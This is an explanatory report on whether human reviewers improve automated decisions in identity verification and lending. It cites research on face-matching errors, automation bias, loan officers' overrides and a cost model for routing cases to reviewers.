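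This works only if nobody but Ruth can use her electronic identity. ETSI concedes that even some electronic identities officially rated "high" can be vulnerable to phishing, which the company checking the login can't control. A fraudster who persuades Ruth to approve a login gets an account in her name, whereas Jana in Cologne would at least have asked Ruth why she wanted the account.

Ruth may also still need a face check if her electronic identity has the lower rating of "substantial", which reaches only the Baseline level. To reach Extended, she has to go through a full document check or provide a new image of her face, which software compares with one from an earlier check, with or without an officer. Wallets could therefore remove many video checks, but companies would still need to run them for customers whose electronic identity isn't strong enough or who have none.

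The table compares the remote procedures that use a document or other evidence of identity.

| Procedure | Who decides | When | Evidence | Checks on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German video call | Trained employee, who must stop at any doubt | During the call | Document on camera, live answers, one-time number | Training at least yearly; no error rate |
| European standard, recorded session with an officer | Officer, alone or with software | During or after the session | Video of the face; document on camera or chip data | Laboratory tests of the video defences; company's own error goals for face matching; yearly training for officers |
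| European standard, software only | Software | During or after the session | Video of the face and digital document | The same tests and goals; for qualified certificates from August 2027, targets at least as strict as for hybrid checks |
| US guideline, remote with an agent | Agent or trusted referee | During the video session | Identity evidence, checked against reliable records | Training for agents; monitoring of fraud checks |
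| US guideline, remote without an agent | Software, with a referee recommended for failed fraud checks | During the session; later if a referee steps in | Identity evidence, checked against reliable records | Monitoring of fraud checks; independent testing recommended |

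## Do human checkers notice false faces and forged documents?

An operator who checks a customer by video has to decide whether the customer is the person in a photograph. People often get this wrong, even when it is their job. Passport officers in one experiment accepted about one impostor in seven, and other experiments show that people miss more impostors when impostors are rare, as they are among a bank's new customers. The best software now compares faces more accurately than most people. But comparing faces does not catch a fraudster who has put his own photograph on a copy of someone else's identity card, because his face matches the photograph.

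### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

In the 1990s, the psychologist Richard Kemp and his colleagues tested whether photographs on credit cards would prevent fraud. They took over a London supermarket and sent in 44 students, each with four photo cards, some showing the shopper and others showing somebody else. According to The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit*, the six cashiers accepted more than half of the fraudulent cards, even though the team had warned them to look for fraud. Times Higher Education reported that they also rejected many genuine cards.

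Six cashiers is a small sample, and checking identities is a minor part of their job. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested specialists, thirty officers at the Sydney passport office. Students came to the officers' desks one at a time, and the officers had ten seconds to compare each student with a photograph on a laptop. About half of the photographs showed someone else. The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

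The test was easier than real work because the photographs were only a few days old and the team had to pick each impostor from a group of 17 students, whereas a real fraudster can look for a document whose owner resembles him. It was also harder in one way, because the students didn't know whether the laptop showed their own photograph, so an officer couldn't catch an impostor by noticing that he was nervous.

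Two years later, the team asked 27 officers and 38 students to compare pairs of photographs, with no time limit. Each pair had a new photograph from a phone or web camera and another that was two years old or came from an official document. A reviewer sees a similar pair when a customer uploads a selfie and a passport. Together, the two groups accepted 11% of the false pairs and rejected 29% of the genuine ones. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall.

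White and colleagues suggest that an ID photo looks less like its owner as the years pass, but no more like anyone else. A bank that relies on people to compare selfies with old passport photos may therefore turn away many genuine customers.

Seeing the customer live doesn't make the comparison itself any easier, according to earlier research that White and colleagues cite. But officers in these experiments couldn't ask questions or request another pose, so the results may underestimate what a good operator can catch on a live call, though they don't show by how much.

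Searching a list of similar faces is harder still. A bank might use software to look for existing customers who resemble Ruth, in case she is opening a second account under a false name. The software returns several faces, and a person decides whether any is hers. In White, Dunn and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), untrained participants got more than half of such lists wrong. Passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day at work did no better.

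### Do training and selection help?

Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course in comparing faces part by part. The course apparently didn't help, and accuracy was unrelated to how long an officer had been in the job. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Vikram, the official on the Indian video call, is in the same position. If he approves an impostor, the bank may not find out for months, and perhaps nobody will tell him.

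In one study, cited by Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, German passport officers did outperform novices. But the officers who had been in the job longest did worse, so their initial training may have helped and then worn off.

Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for the courts, have much more training. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested 57 of them. They also tested 30 reviewers, who have similar training but make faster and less rigorous checks, and 13 super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for faces. Fingerprint examiners and students served as comparison groups. All the participants and four face-matching programs rated the same difficult pairs of photographs on a scale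 from "same person" to "different people".

The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a participant gives a higher "same person" rating to a random genuine pair than to a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The last column below converts each score into the share of pairs a participant would misjudge with the best possible rating cut-off. The conversion assumes that half the pairs are false and that ratings for genuine and false pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

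| Group or program | Median AUC | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 0.93 | 15% |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 | 21% |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 25% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 31% |
| Students | 0.68 | 37% |
| Program from 2015 | 0.68 | 37% |
| Program from 2016 | 0.76 | 31% |
| First program from 2017 | 0.85 | 23% |
| Second program from 2017 | 0.96 | 11% |

UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article by one of the researchers, gives lower figures, with errors under 10% for professionals and over 30% for students. These appear to be 1 minus each group's score, which isn't an error rate.

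The examiners' lead over the students may not come from training alone. People who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners, and the examiners had three months to finish the test, while the students did it in one session. A video operator has minutes at most for each check. Individual scores also varied widely. Every specialist group included someone who scored below the typical student, and 35% of the examiners beat the best program.

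That variation is the main argument for selecting checkers by ability. White and colleagues found that some passport officers made no mistakes while others got more than 30% of faces wrong, and they note that such differences persist when people retake the test. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult matching test, examiners 90% and students 82%. Only seven super-recognisers took part, and the gap between them and the examiners could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a bank could get very good face matchers by testing people before hiring them. The selfie-to-passport test in *Selecting police super-recognisers* would be suitable.

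Training is less promising. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes face-matching ability as rather resistant to training. White and colleagues see some potential in training that gives people feedback on their answers, although the gains have so far been modest. Germany and India nevertheless require training rather than a test.

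People with a natural talent for recognising faces may also express doubt differently from trained examiners. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. This matters for video identity checks in Germany, where an operator has to end the call if she is uncertain. An operator who rarely feels uncertain will seldom end a call for that reason, which is acceptable only if her judgements are almost always correct.

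People become much worse at spotting impostors during a single long session, according to research cited in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018). *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither compulsory rests nor moving people between desks kept their accuracy up.

### When almost every customer is genuine

In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs are false, meaning they show two different people. That is a much higher share of impostors than any bank encounters. Mueller and colleagues report that in a 2014 study by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed 25% of the false pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth of it. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more false pairs when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

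In *You shall not pass*, an experiment with fake identity documents, people made more mistakes on whichever kind of pair was rare, whether 20% of the pairs were false or 20% were genuine. Boredom doesn't fit this result. People apparently learn which answer is usually right and then need less evidence to give it, much as a bank does when it accepts lower scores from its face-matching software.

Accepting applicants more readily can reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply for accounts and ten are impostors. A strict operator accepts one impostor and rejects 59 genuine customers, while a relaxed one accepts five impostors and rejects ten genuine customers. The relaxed operator makes 15 mistakes instead of 60, so she looks better on most measures of performance, even though she has let in five times as many impostors.

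The effect could well be larger in banking than in the laboratory. *You shall not pass* estimates that fewer than 1% of travellers present a fake document, and argues that experiments with 20% false pairs therefore understate the errors in real identity checks. Mueller and colleagues say the effect also appears among professionals.

The strength of the effect depends on which customers an operator sees. Vikram sees every applicant, so nearly everyone he talks to is genuine. A reviewer who sees only the people the software has rejected has much less reason to assume that the next face is genuine. In the example at the start, with a threshold of 75, she would see 18 impostors among 67 people, or more than a quarter.

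The participants in these experiments also lost nothing by accepting an impostor. Mueller and colleagues think that officials who know the consequences of missing a false document might be less biased towards acceptance. That is plausible, but a bank's operators may also have targets for completed calls, which would make them more inclined to accept. A bank could find out which pressure is stronger by planting false identities in its calls, although a few among thousands wouldn't make impostors common enough to change what operators expect.

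### When the software answers first

Many systems show the operator the software's answer before she gives her own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect on 343 volunteers, who compared 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each page, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. The labels were right half the time.

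Volunteers accepted 25% of the false pairs when the label was "same person", 17% when it was "different people" and 19% when there was no label. The labels shifted their answers to genuine pairs in the same direction. They changed how similar two faces had to look for volunteers to accept them as the same person, but not how well volunteers could tell faces apart, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

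It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers distrusted people than computers. So someone checking another person's decision can lose their independence just as someone checking software can. The auditor who examines Vikram's video session already knows that Vikram approved the customer. A bank that wants a fresh opinion could include some sessions that officials rejected and hide the outcomes from the auditor.

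Real software is right far more often than those labels, so following it usually helps. The table shows the average accuracy of three groups of people who compared faces first on their own and then with a program's answer. The first two rows come from Carragher and colleagues, and the third comes from *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). For each group, the researchers added a few errors to a real program's results to see whether people would catch them.

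| Participants | People alone | People with the program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 volunteers | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| 160 volunteers | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| 129 volunteers, with 2 to 10 seconds per pair | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

In every row, people did better with the program than without it, but worse than the program alone. They overruled some of its correct answers and followed some of its wrong ones. Only 12 of the 160 volunteers in the second row expected to improve on the program's accuracy, so most seem to have foreseen this result.

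These were untrained volunteers looking at still photographs. A skilled examiner might use the program's answers better, and Carragher and colleagues did find a few people who made no mistakes with its help. Three others had made no mistakes without it, but each then made one to three when they could see its answers. That may be chance, because the two halves of the test used different faces.

When Hua and colleagues' program was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. People switched to the wrong answer in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing, compared with 7% of those where they had felt certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that a program's answer influenced people more when the faces wore masks. Operators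 are therefore likely to rely on the software most when the images are poor, such as a blurred video and a ten-year-old photograph, although the software may also be less reliable on such images.

Having the operator answer before seeing the program's decision is a sensible precaution, but these results suggest that it isn't enough. Hua and colleagues' volunteers answered first, and many changed their minds after they saw the decision.

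Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces to compare, 10% of which were false, and truthfully told them that a face-matching program had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. For each pair, participants answered alone, then saw the program's result and answered again. One group saw only "match" or "mismatch", while another saw a similarity score, with an explanation of what it meant and where the threshold was.

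The program made no mistakes on these faces, but nobody in either group got every pair right. Both groups were about equally good at telling the faces apart. But those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more willing to accept false pairs, even in the answers they gave before seeing the program's result, apparently because they had come to expect matches after a long run of them. They also became too confident about the pairs on which the program was least certain. The group that saw scores was more cautious when a score was close to the threshold.

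A bank that shows its operators anything should therefore show them the score and the threshold. The same proportion of false pairs produced different amounts of bias depending on what people saw, so the effect of rare impostors isn't fixed.

### Averaging two independent answers

The alternative is to have the operator judge without seeing the software's answer, then combine the two judgements. Phillips and colleagues tried this in 2018 by averaging each examiner's ratings with a program's scores. With the best program, the median AUC rose to a perfect 1.0, higher than for a pair of examiners. Averaging with the 2015 program, which was no better than a student, did not improve accuracy.

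Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when averaging helps. They used the results of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, who had each spent up to 30 seconds on each of 84 pairs of photographs. The people had rated each pair from 1 (certainly the same person) to 5 (certainly different people). A program had measured the distance between the two faces, and the team converted each distance *s* to the human scale:

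*rescaled score* = (*s* − *s*<sub>min</sub>) / (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *s*<sub>min</sub>) × (*h*<sub>max</sub> − *h*<sub>min</sub>) + *h*<sub>min</sub>

Here *s*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>max</sub> are the program's smallest and largest distances, and *h*<sub>min</sub> and *h*<sub>max</sub> are the ends of the human scale. Suppose the distances run from 0 to 100 and Ruth's is 75. Her rescaled score is 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4, which corresponds to leaning towards "different people". If the operator is certain that it is Ruth and gives her a 1, the average is 2.5, and she passes if the cut-off is 3. If the operator only leaned towards "same person" and gave her a 2, the average would be 3, equal to the cut-off.

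Averaging helped most when the person and the program were about equally accurate. A less accurate person could still improve on the program's result if their AUC was within about 0.09 of the program's, for example 0.855 against 0.947. Including most people below that range gave worse results than using the program alone. The team got the best results by averaging the program's scores only with those of people within the range, and using the program alone in place of the others.

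A bank would need to know how accurate each operator is before applying this rule, but the European standard doesn't require it to find out. People can also help less as the software improves. Carragher and colleagues note that many leading programs now exceed 99.9% accuracy on high-quality images, and few operators come close to that. Operators are more likely to be useful on poor images, which is relevant when a bank decides which cases to refer to them.

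Averaging the operator's and the software's answers might also not count in law as meaningful human involvement, even though it is the most accurate way to combine them. The ICO expects a reviewer to have the authority to change a result, but an operator who supplies half of an average can't overrule the software, and may not even know what it found. A bank could average the answers first and then let another person reverse the outcome, but that person would be open to the same influence as Howard and colleagues' volunteers.

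### Forged documents and artificial faces

Every impostor in these experiments used a real photograph of someone else. Fraudsters also have other methods, and in some of them the two faces match.

| What the fraudster does | Do the faces match? | What could expose him |
|---|---|---|
| Presents Ruth's own passport | No, though he may resemble her | Comparing the faces |
| Puts his photograph on a copy of her card | Yes | Checking the card's security features or digital signature |
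| Alters the video so that he appears to have her face | Yes | Checks for altered or injected video; questions only Ruth could answer |

Only the fraudster in the top row has to get past a face comparison. In the other two cases, even a perfect super-recogniser or program would correctly report that the faces match. Hiring better face matchers would not stop these two kinds of fraud, and might make a bank overconfident.

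We therefore can't use the passport officers' 14% to estimate how many forged cards or altered videos an operator would miss. Jana, the German operator, might do much better with a forged card, because a hologram that fails to change colour when Ruth tilts it is a clearer sign of fraud than a slightly different nose. She might do worse with an altered video if the fraudster's software leaves no visible traces when a hand passes across the face.

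A bank's planted tests should therefore cover borrowed documents, forged documents and altered video separately. They should also include genuine customers with old photographs or poor connections, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. The bank would need to update its results for altered video often, since operators who can spot current fakes may miss newer ones.

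## Do loan reviewers correct the errors of credit models?

Loan reviewers are harder to test than officers who check passport photographs, because nobody knows whether a loan was a good idea until the borrower has repaid it or stopped paying. The evidence so far suggests that reviewers who have only the information the credit model uses usually do worse than the model. They can improve on it when they have information it lacks, though tiredness or a sales target can cancel the gain.

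### A lending game for bankers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a game that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, used to test reviewers. In February 2023 the team recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that returned 300. They could repay any amount of the 300, and repaid 108 on average. They also added up numbers for five minutes as a test for an imaginary job.

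The team then trained models to predict who would repay well and who would be good at sums. A "generic" model used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the lending task from 92% to 85%.

That summer 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no advice, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The team told them plainly whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Each banker earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had paid back, so they had a reason to choose well.

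Participants hardly used the models' advice. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, gives the bankers' results separately from the recruiters'.

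| Advice | Bankers: points repaid by chosen applicants | If they had followed the model | Recruiters: sums solved by chosen applicants | If they had followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without advice, the bankers did no better than picking applicants at random, and the advice didn't help them. Those who saw the generic model's grades would have gained ten more points for every 100 they lent if they had followed the model. The team notes that such research now usually finds that people given a model's recommendations decide no better than people without them, and worse than if they had followed the recommendations.

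The table probably overstates the models' accuracy, because they scored the same 528 people whose behaviour they were trained on, while a real credit model has to score new applicants. The bankers also lacked most of what a loan officer could use, such as a credit report or a telephone. But the experiment is a reasonable test of a reviewer like Tom, who has a minute for each file and sees little beyond the model's data.

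The volunteers in the face-matching experiments often accepted a program's mistakes. These bankers had the opposite problem: they were reluctant to take a machine's advice even when it was good, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

### What the advice did to bias

Without the advice, the participants as a whole favoured women and Germans. This preference came from the human resources professionals, since the bankers didn't discriminate by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income. The results on how the advice changed bias combine the two professions.

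The fair model removed the preference for women. The generic model strongly favoured men, and its grades shifted people's choices towards men too. The size of this shift is less clear, because the team's summary describes new discrimination against women, while the detailed results describe a reduced bias against men overall, with a reversal mainly among male participants.

The generic model also favoured Germans, and Italian applicants did worse when participants saw its grades. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians without the model. The fair model, which had no data on nationality, did not change the German participants' bias against Italians.

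So the participants took in enough of the generic model's advice to pick up its bias, but not enough to benefit from its accuracy. A lender whose officers often disagree with a model therefore shouldn't assume that they are correcting its bias.

Prejudiced reviewers didn't use a fair model's grades as a neutral starting point to discriminate more precisely, which the team had also worried might happen. People who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but no more so with advice than without it.

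The team afterwards interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one who worked in finance. Another described a workplace where staff could depart from the software's risk estimate if they had spoken to the customer and could justify it. Several wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out.

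The display simplified the model's reasoning into a column of pluses and minuses, which made the model seem to add up an applicant's characteristics one by one, so many participants also thought they were better than it at seeing how those characteristics fit together. The model did not work that way, and the team suggests that people may be the ones who add things up. Participants who reported relying on the model followed it no more often than the rest, so asking reviewers how they use a model is a poor way to find out.

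EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends setting guidelines on overriding the AI, monitoring final decisions, and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Giving reviewers this data would cost little and would address the interviewees' complaint about feedback.

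### Suppliers with a slider

Lenders often know things about their customers that credit models don't capture. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether this knowledge helps. They worked with 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. A credit-scoring company used a neural network to give the suppliers a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. In December 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew.

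The suppliers could already depart from the recommended limits, and their lending differed from those limits by 62% on average, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. These departures grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, shifting credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

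Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. Their debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency.

The improvement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts. The extra discretion made no difference to payments from public companies or from private firms with accounts, perhaps because the model already had enough data on them. The suppliers' notes show some of what they knew about their customers that a scoring model would not. One customer, for example, had promised that it would "eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start.

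Discretion made payments *worse* where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. However, total orders rose by 68% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payers to win sales, although the researchers couldn't match the orders to individual customers. If so, they were pursuing sales, which the model had not been built to predict, rather than misjudging the risk.

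Trade credit differs considerably from a personal loan because it is short-term, carries no interest and is tied to a sale. The experiment also covered only two months, the researchers hadn't registered their choice of subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The random assignment still makes it better evidence than a comparison of lenders who chose how much discretion to allow.

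### Car loans and complicated files

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used a randomised experiment in car lending to compare human underwriting with automated underwriting, in which an algorithm assesses the application and sets the terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The profit figure is more informative, because an underwriter can cut defaults just by refusing more people.

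Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Underwriters had an incentive to offer cheap loans to win business.

This fits poorly with the common view that software should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. But a case can be hard because the file contains a lot of information or because it lacks something important. The car lender's underwriters struggled with complex cases, which require the kind of data processing that computers do well. The suppliers with the slider did best with firms that had little on record.

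Ruth's file isn't hard in either sense, because it looks complete and the model can process it easily. But some of the debts in it belong to another woman, and neither experiment measured how often reviewers notice that kind of mistake.

### Thirty minutes with the borrower

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses gives its loan officers much more time than Tom gets. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company let an AI model decide every application from 2021 until mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow. The company therefore hired loan officers. The model now collects over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, and at what amount, interest rate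 and term. An officer reads the model's report, meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit from the officers' decisions with the estimated profit from the model's recommendations. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or roughly 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000, though they improved on the model in 52% of cases. Their effect on profit varied between loans by much more than this average, with the middle half spread over more than six percentage points.

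In 61% of these loans, the officer had approved someone the model would have refused. Estimating the model's profit on those loans requires an assumption about what the company would otherwise have done with the money. In one version of the calculation, the researchers assumed that it would have lent the money to somebody else at its usual rate, which didn't change their conclusions about when officers help. But the company had hired officers because it was approving too few loans. If the money would otherwise have sat idle, the officers may have been worth more to the company than the average suggests.

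The officers did better when their notes recorded facts from outside the data, such as who the borrower's suppliers were, whether relatives would help with repayments or why somebody was suing the business. They did worse when they had a personal connection with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues or were unfamiliar with the industry. They also did worse at the busiest hours, in the half hour before dinner and at the end of the day on Fridays, when weekly targets were due.

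Complexity and fatigue explained more of the variation than personal connections and targets did, and much more than outside facts did. These are correlations in one company's records, and officers who write long notes may differ from their colleagues in other ways. In July 2024, however, the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, outside facts added more value and personal connections did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more damage. Officers apparently had more to think about once they had to worry about defaults, so a lender that makes its reviewers accountable for defaults may also need to give them fewer files.

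### Disagreeing in the right cases

Two field experiments on small loans looked at what helps reviewers to override the model in the right cases.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) varied how much information evaluators at a large Asian microloan company received and whether the software explained its recommendations. Evaluators who received only a large amount of information, or only explanations, did not improve on the software. Those who received both reduced defaults below the level the software achieved alone, and the gap between men and women narrowed. The combination seems to have made evaluators think again. They connected new details with others that had been overlooked, which sometimes exposed the software's mistakes.

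In an interview about his later paper, *The Power of Disagreement*, Lu says the loan software was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Arizona State University, 2026). Evaluators who could see the factors behind a recommendation didn't override the software much more often, but they chose better cases to override, mainly those in which the factors seemed to contradict each other. Lu says this reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans, although too much disagreement with the software made decisions worse.

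An explanation could help Tom in the same way. If the screen shows that missed payments lowered Ruth's score, but that never being late with her rent or phone bill raised it, the mismatch gives him a reason to open the full credit report.

The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study also saw explanations, which didn't help, but they had only the six characteristics on the screen. An explanation can direct a reviewer to a likely mistake, but she still needs other information to check whether it is one.

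People may fail to correct the largest errors in advice they are allowed to adjust. In an experiment unrelated to credit, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at a Swiss technical university to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from equally accurate people. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. According to the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the students adjusted advice with large errors less often, and by less, than advice with small errors.

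### Does a person make advice more convincing?

Customers may trust a decision more because a person took part in it, whether or not that person improved it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this through an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The experiment concerned investment advice rather than lending decisions, although the investments were shares in other people's personal loans.

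The bank's advisers saw recommendations from an AI model and had the final say. They changed the kind of advice the bank gave, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that an adviser had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, particularly for riskier investments. Whether the bank described the same advice as coming from an adviser and an AI or from an adviser alone made no significant difference. A follow-up online experiment suggested that customers found the adviser's involvement reassuring but didn't think it had improved the advice.

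The customers gained in this case because the advice was worth following, but the researchers recognise that they might have trusted poor advice for the same reason. Yang and colleagues didn't test refusals, where a similar effect would be worrying. If a letter tells Ruth that an officer has reviewed her application, she may be less inclined to object, even if the officer spent only ten seconds on it.

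### Overrides that nobody can score

To judge a loan reviewer's overrides, a lender has to compare them with what borrowers later did, and for many overrides it can't make that comparison.

| Model | Tom | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid, so it can score the override |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing, because there was no loan |
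| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing, because there was no loan |

The second and third rows are both overrides, but only the second produces evidence. Researchers also lack evidence on the third. Costello and colleagues point out that most loan data doesn't identify good applicants whom lenders turned away, which is partly why earlier research concentrated on how officers spot bad ones. They couldn't observe refusals directly either, so in one check they assumed that a supplier had refused any customer who disappeared from its records.

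The missing results can easily outweigh the visible ones. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a default costs it *L*. A group of loans breaks even when the share that default is

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With invented figures of €600 for *g* and €5,400 for *L*, that is 10%. Tom approves 100 people the model would have refused, and eight of them default. The 92 good loans earn €55,200 and the eight bad ones lose €43,200, so his overrides earn the lender €12,000.

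Tom has also refused 100 people the model would have approved. These refusals lost the lender €60,000 if all of them would have repaid, but saved it €60,000 if 20 would have defaulted. His overrides as a whole could therefore have lost €48,000 or gained €72,000, and the lender can't tell which from its own records.

Even the €12,000 could be luck. An officer whose chosen loans default at exactly the break-even rate would still see eight or fewer defaults in 100 loans about one time in three. To measure a default rate of around 10% to within two percentage points, the lender would need about 860 such loans, which could take one officer years, and the model would probably have changed by then.

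For the applicants Tom approved after the model rejected them, the lender should also compare the actual default rate with the rate the model predicted. These applicants have low scores, so they will probably default more often than the borrowers the model approved, even if Tom judges well. If the model predicted that 20 of the 100 would default and only eight did, Tom probably knew something the model didn't account for.

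There are some ways to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. The Joint Research Centre used a game in which every applicant had already decided how much to pay back, so the team knew what the rejected ones would have done. A real lender can sometimes learn from credit reference agencies how the people it refused handled loans from other companies. But those loans may have been smaller or more expensive, and some applicants won't have found one.

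A lender can randomly assign applications to software or to officers, as in the car-loan experiment, and compare the profits of the two without knowing whether each refused applicant would have repaid. The lender learns which method earns more, but not which applicants it wrongly refused.

The most direct method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model or the officer would refuse, and see who repays. This costs money, and some of the borrowers will end up with debts they can't manage. It would also be hard to do lawfully in the EU, because the Consumer Credit Directive has a rule against lending to people who seem unlikely to repay.

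A loan officer's corrections of fact are easier to judge than their opinions about who will repay. If an officer removes another person's debts from an applicant's file, the lender can confirm the correction against the original records the same day, without waiting to see whether the applicant repays. A lender that records why officers override the model can therefore score factual corrections separately from opinions about repayment.

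## How should cases be divided between software and reviewers?

A bank should refer an application to a reviewer when the expected cost of a review, including the reviewer's mistakes, is lower than the expected cost of letting the software decide. So the software usually accepts the safest applicants and refuses the riskiest, and reviewers decide the cases in between. The bank also needs to check a random sample of the people its software accepts, because an impostor who looks genuine won't be referred.

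Some lenders already sort cases roughly this way. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system in banks. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules. The right boundaries between the colours depend on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank.

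### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose the bank's software estimates a probability *p* that Ruth's account application comes from an impostor. A false acceptance costs the bank *A* and a false rejection costs it *R*. The expected cost of accepting her without review is *pA*, and that of rejecting her is (1 − *p*)*R*.

A review costs *c* in staff time. The reviewer also accepts a share *m* of the impostors and refuses a share *f* of the genuine customers. The expected cost of referring Ruth is

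*c* + *pmA* + (1 − *p*)*fR*

The bank should refer her if this is below both *pA* and (1 − *p*)*R*. Solving the two inequalities for *p* gives the range in which a review is worthwhile:

(*c* + *fR*) / ((1 − *m*)*A* + *fR*) < *p* < ((1 − *f*)*R* − *c*) / (*mA* + (1 − *f*)*R*)

If, for illustration, *A* is €1,000, *R* is €50 and *c* is €3, and the reviewer misses 30% of impostors and refuses 5% of genuine customers, the lower limit is 5.5 / 702.5, or about 0.8%, and the upper limit is 44.5 / 347.5, or about 12.8%. Applicants just above the upper limit are nearly seven times as likely to be genuine as not. The software still refuses them, because a false acceptance costs 20 times as much as a false rejection and the reviewer would accept 30% of the impostors.

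A worse reviewer should see fewer cases. The table changes only the share of impostors the reviewer misses.

| Impostors missed | Refer when the probability of fraud is between |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.6% and 22.5% |
| 30% | 0.8% and 12.8% |
| 45% | 1.0% and 8.9% |
| 60% | 1.4% and 6.9% |

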